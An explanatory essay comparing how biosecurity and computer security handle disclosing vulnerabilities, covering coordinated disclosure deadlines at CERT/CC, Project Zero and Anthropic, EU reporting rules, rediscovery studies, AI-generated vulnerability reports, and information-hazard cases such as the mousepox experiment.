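# Biosecurity and Computer Security on Disclosing Vulnerabilities, and What Each Offers AI Work

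## How the two fields differ on publishing what is dangerous

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. The weakness may be in software, in a safeguard such as a DNA synthesis company's checks on its orders, or in a population's defences against disease. The finder, whoever discovers the weakness, has to decide whom to tell, how much and when. In computer security, most finders first tell the vendor, the company or project that makes the product and can change it, and tell the public soon afterwards. By then the vendor has usually released a patch, a change that removes or reduces the vulnerability. In biosecurity, the effort to keep disease from spreading through accident or malice, many people stay quiet about a threat that has no fix, or tell only a few defenders who could reduce the harm, such as a government agency or a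 group that could develop a drug.

Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (August 2023) states the contrast most clearly. Kaufman came from software engineering and had worked in biosecurity for about a year. He starts with three habits that he considers good in computer security and bad in biosecurity.

One habit is openness. Finders write up a vulnerability in depth, partly to teach readers how to find others like it, and if the vendor needs time they hold the details back for a few months, say 90 days. He calls this "full disclosure", but specialists usually keep that name for publishing everything at once, without waiting for a patch. His description is closer to coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix the flaw hear first and the public hears after a patch or an agreed date. Another habit is breaking things in order to fix them. People who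 get hold of a new system are expected to try to compromise it and, if the attack works by hand, to build a demonstration that does it in milliseconds. They also publish their search tools, including fuzzers, which feed malformed input to a program until it crashes. Curiosity is also part of the culture. An engineer who notices a hint of a vulnerability digs until its full depth is clear, and ignores anyone who says "you don't need to know that".

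Someone who brings these habits to biosecurity finds that people discourage the search for vulnerabilities, keep quiet about the ones they know of, and talk a lot about information hazards. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information need not be technical. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri told a compatriot that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to produce.

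Kaufman says all this will feel very strange to a computer person, "and potentially rotten". His explanation is that the two fields differ in what happens once people know about a vulnerability. With computers, the companies responsible for a product can fix it, and disclosure has helped build a norm that they should do so promptly. People writing new software can avoid the same mistake, and end users have a range of effective and fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. Biology has no vendor, a fix for one specific threat can take years, and a general fix may not exist. Protecting people in the meantime could be hugely expensive.

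On this argument, publication is justified when it leads quickly to a patch, but not when it mostly informs attackers. Bakerlee and Alexanian reach the same view in their guidance for newcomers on an introductory biosecurity course. They write that patching a specific biological vulnerability will often be "vastly harder" than patching a computer. They add that knowing about the specific threat often wouldn't change anyone's plans, because better indoor air, protective equipment and vaccine platforms that can switch quickly to a new disease are worth building whichever pathogen comes. If they are right, publication has little benefit to weigh against its harm. They therefore ask course members not to brainstorm new ways to hurt people with biology, and to stick to well-known historical cases.

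### A world without computer security

To explain the biosecurity view to computer security people, Kaufman asks them to imagine a world where the Morris worm, a self-copying program that choked much of the early internet in 1988, never happened, and neither did the later Blaster and Samy outbreaks. A few people separately discovered SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as a command on the site's database, but kept it private. Computer security never became a field, but automation continued. This world has driverless cars, robot surgeons and simple software agents, all with the security of the original Sendmail, an early mail program notorious for its holes. The people who wrote this software moved on long ago, and nobody remembers how any of it works. Someone who put in serious effort could cause immense destruction, but this doesn't happen because the people with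 the skill have better things to do.

He says that bringing modern computer security culture into that world would not go well. The world he describes has no maintainers, no experience of attack, and a heavy dependence on the machines, but the lack of maintainers seems to matter most. With nobody to fix the flaws, each detailed write-up would stay useful to attackers, whereas with maintainers a wave of publication would be painful but cars and surgical robots would start to get safer.

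Some commenters on the post were not persuaded. One argued that the imagined world was unstable, and so almost impossible, because people would exploit bugs, build on each other's work and organise as soon as they noticed they could get an advantage, or even a laugh, out of it. This commenter thought a world could exist without norms of disclosure, but not without exploitation. Another argued that so much wealth sits behind computer systems that a norm of silence would create a tremendous financial incentive to defect, and that nothing comparable exists in biosecurity.

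He answered that he didn't think history could have gone that way either, and that the example was meant to show that norms people rightly admire in one situation could fit another very badly. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment, and the point about money supports his argument. If computer flaws are profitable, thieves will find them whether or not honest people publish, so silence mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Silence is more likely to work for biological flaws if they rarely make anyone money.

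Secrecy may not hold. Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that even if twenty-four people each think of a hazard and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can disclose it irreversibly. They expect that someone less careful will eventually talk. But they argue that the years before then are valuable, and that other people can be slow to reach the same idea, as Wallace was when he arrived at natural selection about 20 years after Darwin.

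They offer a calculation, which they call contrived. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and would become widely known in 10 years if everyone now kept quiet. Publishing it today would lengthen the exposure from 20 years to 30, so if risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total. They describe this as 2.5 percentage points of extra risk. That seems to be a slip, since it would be true only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. The total risk grows by 2.5% of its original size, so a 30-year risk of 10% would become 10.25%. This is still a large increase from one disclosure, but the case for silence now depends heavily on the size of the underlying risk, which nobody knows.

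The reader who had called the imagined world unstable argued that such a society has climbed a rickety pile of junk, and that leaving its norms alone lets the pile keep growing. The respondent replied that applying computer security's norms to biology without adjustment would very likely kill everyone, and that there are other ways to make progress. He contrasted biology with AI agents, which people began attacking and discussing before society depended on them, a chance nobody had with living things. He had in mind prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that an AI system reads.

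Others in the thread doubted that a disease could kill everyone. One participant replied that they were wrong, but "probably can't get into why". Without the reasons, anyone who didn't already trust the participant couldn't judge the claim.

Another objection was that if biology is so dangerous, all of it should be closed down, since understanding how something works is most of the way to attacking it. He compared that to shutting down all computing out of concern about AI. He said it could be clearly right to close some areas and clearly wrong to close others, and contrasted research into predicting which pathogens could cause a pandemic with research into pest-resistant crops. This is sensible, but it means that no single rule about publication could cover all of biology.

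One commenter made a different complaint, that computer security is itself in pretty bad shape, and that it isn't obvious things would be worse if the discoverers of SQL injection and similar flaws had told only governments, operators of critical infrastructure and other researchers. There is decent evidence that the field is in bad shape. CISA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that manufacturers still ship products with SQL injection flaws, despite two decades of wide publicity and the availability of effective remedies. This weakens the claim that developers learn from disclosure, since many evidently don't, or their employers don't give them the time.

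The second half is harder to support. Criminals can make money from SQL injection, so by the argument about money they would probably have found it without publication, and developers who want to avoid it would have had nothing to read. The alert shows that publicity is not enough to get a class of flaw fixed, but it gives no reason to think that silence would have fixed more.

Severity alone doesn't settle what the finder of a flaw should do. If a deadly flaw has a quick patch, its deadliness is a reason to publicize it sooner. Greater severity does make a wrong decision more harmful, whether the mistake is publishing or withholding. One commenter thought the post ignored the obvious difference that most computer security disasters damage finances or reputations, while a biological one can kill a great many people. The post doesn't list this among its reasons, but the world it imagines has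 robot surgeons and driverless cars, so computer failures there kill people too.

According to one comment, most people in biosecurity have ties to the universities that do the dangerous research, so they resemble a big company's in-house security department more than independent hackers, and anyone who behaved as hackers do would be shunned. The comment gives an impression without data. Still, computer security people defend openness because vendors have tried to hide flaws and silence researchers, and a norm of discretion can protect an institution's reputation as easily as it protects the public.

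### The older culture in biology

Kaufman's post is limited as evidence. He says he has little experience in either field, having spent a year in biosecurity and picked up some computer security while doing other engineering. His view that disclosure has been "tremendously positive" for computers is an overall impression, and he adds that computer security has not always worked this way and still doesn't everywhere.

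The more important qualification is that the caution he describes is common among effective altruists and people who see the world similarly, but not among biologists in general. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. The caution causes friction even within the movement. In a guide to biological information hazards written for effective altruists, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that the cry of "Info hazard!" ends discussions by fiat, since the reasons for stopping might be hazardous too. Concerned people who can't discuss the rules may take the conversation to a forum that has no rules.

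Biology's older norms developed when the main threats were natural. A virus can't use published research, so publishing everything posed no danger. He considers the resulting culture even more open than computer security's and very poorly suited to the present.

Governments and funders built that openness into their rules. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the US government concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. Funders increasingly require scientists to put their data in the public domain, and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work. By contrast, Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, point out that American law has treated all information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946,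 and that officials must formally declassify it before anyone may publish it.

The open science movement has pushed biology further towards openness by encouraging researchers to share code, datasets and step-by-step protocols, and to post preprints, which are papers that go online before peer review. Smith and Sandbrink expect this to improve defences against disease for most biology, because it makes research faster and more reliable, but they worry about a small subset of work on engineering pathogens. The checks on that subset are patchy. In one analysis they cite, 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting, and what they screened for varied. Even careful servers have to make exceptions. medRxiv, which hosts medical preprints, had historically declined work on pathogens that could cause pandemics, but it began accepting such work on the virus behind COVID-19 because other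 scientists needed it quickly.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that scientists share nearly everything once a project is finished but very little while they are planning it, because a rival might get there first. Colleagues therefore don't hear about an experiment when they could still suggest a safer one, and the hazardous result is often already public by the time a debate about safety begins. Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the blog author's employer at the time of the thread, writes that science errs "on the side of spreading all information", including the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions. He then tells readers that he deliberately left the citations out of that paragraph, an omission that would look evasive in computer security writing.

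So biology has at least two cultures, and the boundary between them is moving. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* treats the 2005 publication of the full 1918 influenza genome, and the subsequent reconstruction of the virus, as a landmark case of open data creating a security problem. It proposes moderate remedies: review before submission, occasional delay or redaction of methods, and controlled access to the riskiest datasets. In February 2026, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data much as hospitals handle health records. They fear that AI systems trained on some infectious-disease datasets could help design deadly viruses, and that nobody can recall such data from the open web.

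AI developers have already borrowed from computer security. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term, and according to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, critics of the policy drew their arguments from the same field. The borrowing makes some sense because an AI model has a vendor who can change it. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept published work that tests AI models for biological misuse, because the results can lead developers to change their models and the tests have dealt with known dangers. They are warier of information about a model's ability to come up with new biological weapons. The developer may be able to stop the model from answering, but once an answer is out, the developer cannot fix the human vulnerability it exploits. Someone who discovers such a capability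 has found both a software flaw and a biological threat, and has to decide which field's practice to follow for each.

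## How coordinated disclosure works in computer security

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the vendor doesn't know about it. On 10 August 2026 the team sent Oracle reports of five flaws in VirtualBox, a program that runs a simulated computer inside a real one. According to Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log of the team's reports, Oracle fixed all five on 15 September, 36 days later, and the patch began reaching users the same day. The case was uneventful, but most disclosure rules exist for vendors who behave worse than Oracle did.

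### From discovery to write-up

The finder first confirms that the flaw is real by reproducing it, then works out which versions have it and usually builds a proof of concept, a small demonstration that triggers the flaw on the finder's own copy of the program. The vendor can run the demonstration to verify the flaw.

Then the finder reports the flaw privately, if the vendor has provided a way to do so. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) covers advice that CISA and four allied agencies gave vendors that July. The agencies advise vendors to publish a disclosure policy, put contact details in a standard file called security.txt, keep flaw reports separate from ordinary customer support, and reply, ideally within two or three business days. The advice drew on CISA's own recent experience. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher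 at the security company GitGuardian, had found keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository. After nine emails went unanswered, he reached CISA through a reporter, who asked the agency about the keys on 15 May.

If a vendor ignores a report, the finder can publish after giving notice or ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the center's staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor themselves. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, even if the vendor doesn't reply. But CERT/CC turns away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or the staff have no time.

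Some vendors reply that there is no flaw, or that nobody could exploit it in practice. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement even when the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, so readers can judge for themselves. Under the security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor that won't fix a flaw or issue an advisory may lose the waiting period altogether.

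Other vendors respond with legal action. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a hacking conference. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. Contracts can also prevent a finder from publishing, so CERT/CC advises people to look into any non-disclosure agreement before they report, and VulnCheck refuses to join reporting programmes that forbid publication. In their July guidance, CISA and its allies ask vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. They also ask vendors to offer a safe harbour, a written assurance that anti-hacking laws permit good-faith research on their products, without which a finder still carries the legal risk.

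A confirmed flaw needs a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number lets an administrator tell that an advisory, a patch and a scanning tool's alert all concern the same flaw. Many large vendors assign numbers for their own products, which CERT/CC prefers, but CERT/CC will assign one if the vendor declines. Without that fallback, a vendor could fix a flaw silently, and customers would have no reason to install the fix quickly.

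The two sides also agree on a disclosure date. If only one vendor is involved, the date is whenever the patch is ready. If dozens of vendors share the flawed code, attackers can use the first patch to find the flaw in products that are still unpatched, so the vendors aim to release their patches on the same day and keep the flaw secret until then under an embargo. CERT/CC gives advance notice to anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, which may include operators of critical infrastructure and vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. Each extra recipient improves the preparation but also makes a leak more likely.

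On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions, the severity and what to install. The CVE record then goes public and, according to CERT/CC, feeds an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The technical write-up, which explains how the flaw works and how the finder reached it, may come later. Under the rule Project Zero followed in August 2026, the write-ups for the five VirtualBox flaws were due 30 days after the patch, on 15 October.

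The delay gives users time to install the patch, but many don't get it that quickly. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, points to an earlier delay that he calls the upstream patch gap. After a vendor fixes a component, phone makers and others who build on it must add the fix to their own products before users can install it.

### How deadlines came about

In a 2007 essay defending full disclosure, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalled that when researchers could only report vulnerabilities privately, companies ignored the reports, trusting that nobody else would notice the flaws, and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. CERT/CC, which the US government had set up after the Morris worm of 1988, generally waited for vendors' patches before it published anything. In 1993, the Bugtraq mailing list gave frustrated researchers a place to post every detail immediately.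 This put pressure on vendors, but it also gave any subscriber information they could use in an attack.

Deadlines were a compromise between the two. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Some people thought this was still far too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he granted that no policy could please both sides. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff at CERT/CC who had grown up with full disclosure.

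CERT/CC still defends its 45-day rule against critics on both sides. To those who want a shorter period, it says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that less time "won't realistically help the problem". To those who would rather keep unpatched flaws secret, it says that finders with no responsible channel often feel they have to publish to make the vendor act. If that is right, more finders would publish on their own if a coordinator promised secrecy than if it promised a publication date. CERT/CC is describing its own experience and gives no figures, but its account fits the history of Bugtraq.

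When Google launched Project Zero in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. After the team published Apple and Microsoft flaws that the companies hadn't fixed in time, Google added a grace period for vendors with a patch scheduled within 14 days after the deadline (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015).

Project Zero used to publish as soon as a vendor fixed a flaw, even if the fix came early, so customers of quick vendors had less time to update than customers of slow ones. In a 2020 trial, described in ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, the team waited the full 90 days by default, even if a fix came sooner. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rule it adopted in 2021. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met that deadline, the details stayed private for 30 days after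 the patch. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The announcement gives no technical details, but it lets companies that use the product know that a fix is coming, so they can press the vendor for it.

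### The rules in November 2026

Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026 for a policy that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls "Full X". The team now publishes X days after the report, whatever the vendor has done by then, with no grace period. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The team will still publish early if the vendor asks or the details are already public, and in rare cases it will still grant more time, as it did for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

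The effect on a vendor depends on how quickly it patches. The VirtualBox write-ups were due on day 66 under the old rule and would have been due on day 90 under Full 90. For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets more time than before, while one that patches on day 83 gets 23 fewer days. Under Full 30, the details would have come out six days before Oracle's patch.

Three days later Anthropic, an AI developer whose models find many flaws, also announced shorter disclosure windows. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. The company will also aim to take a case to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response, down from 30.

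| Finder or coordinator | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, sometimes longer if a standard or a core part of an operating system has to change | Earlier, with no fixed number of days |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| Anthropic | 90 days, then 30 or 45 by severity for reports from January 2027 | 7 days |
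| VulnCheck | 120 days, with no extensions | 7 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one, though a severe flaw does more harm if they find it. But expected harm depends on both the likelihood of discovery and the damage that follows, so a severe flaw is still more urgent to fix. The better argument for a single deadline may be that publishing before the patch is ready also does more harm when the flaw is severe. A shorter deadline for the worst flaws pushes the vendor to work faster, but if the vendor misses it, attackers get the details of those flaws before they are fixed.

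Vendors raised two other objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said that a tight deadline pushes them to fix the flaw it applies to before more serious flaws that have no deadline, and that they may stop trying if they can't meet it. The team shortened the disclosure period in stages partly for these reasons.

### A legal duty to report

Deadlines like these are private rules, and a vendor who ignores one breaks no law. The European Union has now made one part of the process compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which covers most software and anything that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, they must send an early warning within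 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

The manufacturer reports an actively exploited vulnerability once, on a shared platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live that month. The report goes to a national computer emergency team and, except in unusual cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but may delay doing so on security grounds. The option to delay matters because an exploited flaw may have no patch yet, and each additional office that holds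 the details could leak them.

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, binds manufacturers outside the EU who sell there, and requires manufacturers to inform affected users as well. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that it covers open-source stewards, the organisations that support free software projects, to the extent that they take part in development. But the duty would not have applied to the VirtualBox flaws unless someone was already exploiting them. It also sets no deadline for the patch, since the final report is not due until a fix exists, so finders still set that deadline.

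### Whether publication makes vendors faster

The case for deadlines assumes that vendors patch sooner when publication is coming or has happened. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If that chance were constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Open-source projects released patches faster than companies did, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones.

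This is decent evidence, although the flaws weren't randomly assigned to publication. People may leak the flaws that matter most to them, and vendors might have patched those quickly anyway. The analysis adjusted for severity and other differences, but it couldn't account for everything a vendor knows. The data also come from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common. A faster patch isn't always a good one, either, and Project Zero said its 2020 trial was partly meant to encourage more thorough fixes.

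### How often two people find the same flaw

Publishing a flaw before a patch exists is easier to justify if attackers would have found it anyway. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often flaws are discovered independently, and reached quite different rates. Both were relevant to a debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying.

The RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used data that outsiders rarely see, on more than 200 zero-days spanning 14 years. The data came from a private group that develops exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these zero-days had since become public through someone else. In a typical year, about 5.7% of the stock did. On average, a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years before public disclosure, though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a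 half. The rediscovery rate was below 1% over 90 days and above 40% over the whole 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a larger and more ordinary collection of over 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of software projects, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They counted how many had been reported by more than one finder, and estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and about 20% within 90.

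The studies measured different populations of flaws. The group behind the RAND data earned its money from flaws that would stay secret, so it presumably favoured ones that others were unlikely to notice. Browsers and phones attract many finders who use similar tools on the same code, often for a reward, so two of them are more likely to find the same flaw. The studies also differ in what counts as a second discovery. The RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it quiet, as a rival spy agency would, so the true rate for that stock must be at least as high. Project records include private reports but also miss discoveries by attackers. Duplicates stop accumulating in these records once a project fixes a flaw, so the records miss some rediscoveries that would have come later.

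The two figures are useful only as rough bounds on the probability a finder wants, which is the chance that somebody hostile will find a particular flaw before the patch comes out. If a finder holds 100 flaws for 90 days, other people would find fewer than one of them at the RAND rate, so waiting does little harm and a rushed deadline mostly creates risk. At the Android rate they would find about twenty, and a long wait would leave users exposed to flaws that others already know. A single deadline therefore can't suit all software.

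### Patches as instructions for attackers

An older objection to publishing vulnerabilities is that attackers read the write-ups. Attackers can also find a flaw without a write-up, because a patch changes particular lines of a program, and anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, examined records of attacks on decoy computers. On average, flaws with a published patch drew more attacks than either secret flaws or flaws that were public but unpatched. When a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks on it spiked and then declined. Attackers probably learned of the flaw from the patch and then targeted machines that hadn't installed it.

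That finding supports the objection, but it doesn't support silence, because the vendor has to ship the patch at some point and can't keep it from attackers who use the same software. VulnCheck treats any published patch as public disclosure for this reason. The finding does weaken the case for holding back the write-up after the patch ships, though a delay probably still protects users from less skilled attackers who can't read a patch for themselves.

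That group may have shrunk in 2026. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour. This used to take experienced people days. One test on one product doesn't establish how quickly attackers can generally do this, but Silvanovich now treats a gap of zero between patch and exploitation as a reasonable if imperfect model of attackers, which is why Project Zero dropped its 30-day delay in publishing details after a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build an attack even from hints that open-source projects leave in public during an embargo.

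### AI-found flaws and the people who fix them

Independent discovery also seems to have become much more common. When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that April, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The same month, a team published a serious Linux flaw that it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo on another Linux flaw with the companies and projects that distribute Linux, but it lasted only hours because other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it. No distributor had a patch ready.

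Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for finders now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This figure doesn't measure the rediscovery rate, because the total number of reports has also grown and several people may submit the same false alarm. Anthropic says it too sees more rediscovery, but gives no number. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 studies with current data, even though the new deadlines rest on the belief that the rediscovery rate has changed.

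Some people conclude that private reporting has lost most of its point. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, writes that he used to tell new colleagues they owed finders a prompt answer and public credit, because finders brought rare insight and kept it confidential. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models, and the scarce resource is the labour needed to work out which results are real. The Linux kernel project has gone furthest in practice. According to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), the project immediately publishes reports that look AI-generated, on the reasoning that attackers probably know of such flaws already.

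Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, disagrees, arguing that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. The fact that another model could find a flaw also doesn't show that attackers have found it. Valsorda himself points out that attackers, too, have to sort real flaws from false alarms. A published report does that sorting for them.

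Volunteers do most of that work on the defenders' side. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026 because so many people were sending in the same discoveries from the same tools. He asked them to send a patch as well. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began requiring a working proof of concept with each report on its own products.

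At first, the problem with AI vulnerability reports was their poor quality. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. In February he stopped paying rewards, hoping to remove the incentive to send such reports. Reports kept coming, but to his apparent surprise they became good. Good reports take longer to handle, because someone must study each one for hours or days to decide whether it describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and few come with a fix.

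The security company Tuskira tried to measure the backlog by examining 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects over about nine weeks in spring 2026, after its Claude Mythos Preview model had searched their code. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that outside firms judged 90.8% of the reports they checked to be genuine, and that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But only around 6% of the flaws had a visible patch when Tuskira looked. New flaws arrived at about 25 a day, and visible fixes at about 1.5 a day. The 6% is a lower bound, because some projects fix flaws quietly, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Tuskira also estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix inside a large company, so a 30-day deadline would often expire long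 before customers were safe.

Project Zero has had a better experience. Silvanovich told critics that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The entries in the team's log are consistent with her claim. Of the 57 fixes it lists for reports made in 2026, only 19 came within 30 days, and all but one of the slower ones came from companies. Of the six flaws still unfixed past their deadline at the start of November, five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The slow vendors in the log are large companies that could hire more people.

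Volume may explain the difference from Tuskira's result. Project Zero sends a project a handful of carefully tested reports, while Anthropic sent about 1,600 reports to hundreds of projects in two months. Anthropic admits that some of its severe findings are past its own 90-day deadline and still unpublished. It promises to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending any of them a large batch, and to include a patch where it can. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up" without such help.

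Michael Catanzaro has been the only person tracking security reports for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, since 2020. In August 2026 he cut the project's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30, and said the shorter deadline would probably work better for GNOME even without the increase in AI-generated reports. GNOME's maintainers tend either to fix a valid flaw within a few weeks or to leave it until the deadline. He considered the Linux kernel's policy of immediate publication too harsh on maintainers. He also announced that he would stop tracking new reports on 1 November, and had offered in July to train a successor.

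## How biosecurity handles a dangerous finding

Computer security's deadlines start when a finder reports a flaw in a product that people already use. A biologist may have to decide earlier, before doing the work at all, whether to go ahead, because an experiment can create a danger that didn't exist before. The biologist then decides whom to tell, how much detail to write down and whether to publish. Lewis and colleagues examined three well-known cases and concluded that biology's security arrangements, which concentrate on physical materials such as virus stocks, deal poorly with hazardous information.

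"Information Hazards in Biotechnology" makes three recommendations. Scientists and their overseers should try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it. They should consider how much the information would help well-meaning people and how much it would help hostile ones. If they do disclose it, they should choose the method that leaves hostile people at the greatest disadvantage. In two of the paper's three cases, mousepox and influenza, the serious argument began only after the results existed, which was too late to follow the first recommendation.

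### Whether to look for the danger

Someone who gives a virus a new property has made something that could escape from the laboratory as well as give other people ideas, whereas finding a bug doesn't make a program any worse. The biological discovery is also less likely to protect anyone soon, because a fix may take years.

Stopping at a later stage is difficult because colleagues and reviewers already know the result and the scientists want credit for their work. Lewis and colleagues add that a public row over whether a result should have been published draws attention to it. Hostile readers learn which approaches the experts fear most, and scientists who want notoriety or citations get them.

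The mousepox case shows how few options remain once a dangerous result exists. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had genetically altered killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination eradicated. If someone brought smallpox back with a similar alteration, the vaccine might not work.

The researchers published their paper, and the Australian government judged that this was safer than withholding it, mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Some critics thought the result could only endanger people. Others, from the researchers' own institution, said that anyone could have predicted it and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. But some experts thought the paper had helped the field, because it showed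 that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

The claim that the result was predictable supports deciding early. It also weakens the case against publication, at least for skilled attackers, who could have predicted the result too. Even so, Lewis and colleagues worry more about this case than about the toxin described below, because the worst outcome is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilisation. They think arguments for disclosure, such as raising the alarm, may need to be stronger when the stakes are that high.

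There are stories of scientists who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result and threw out their virus stocks without publishing. A successful decision to stay quiet leaves no public record, so nobody can count these cases, and the famous examples are a biased sample.

Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb for predicting which work is risky, because they don't believe anyone can draw a clean line around it. Information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already widely available, supplies the hardest missing piece of a larger puzzle, or can stand in for money, equipment or skill that an attacker lacks. Falling costs can make a harmless result dangerous later. When people are unsure how hazardous something is, they should lean towards caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

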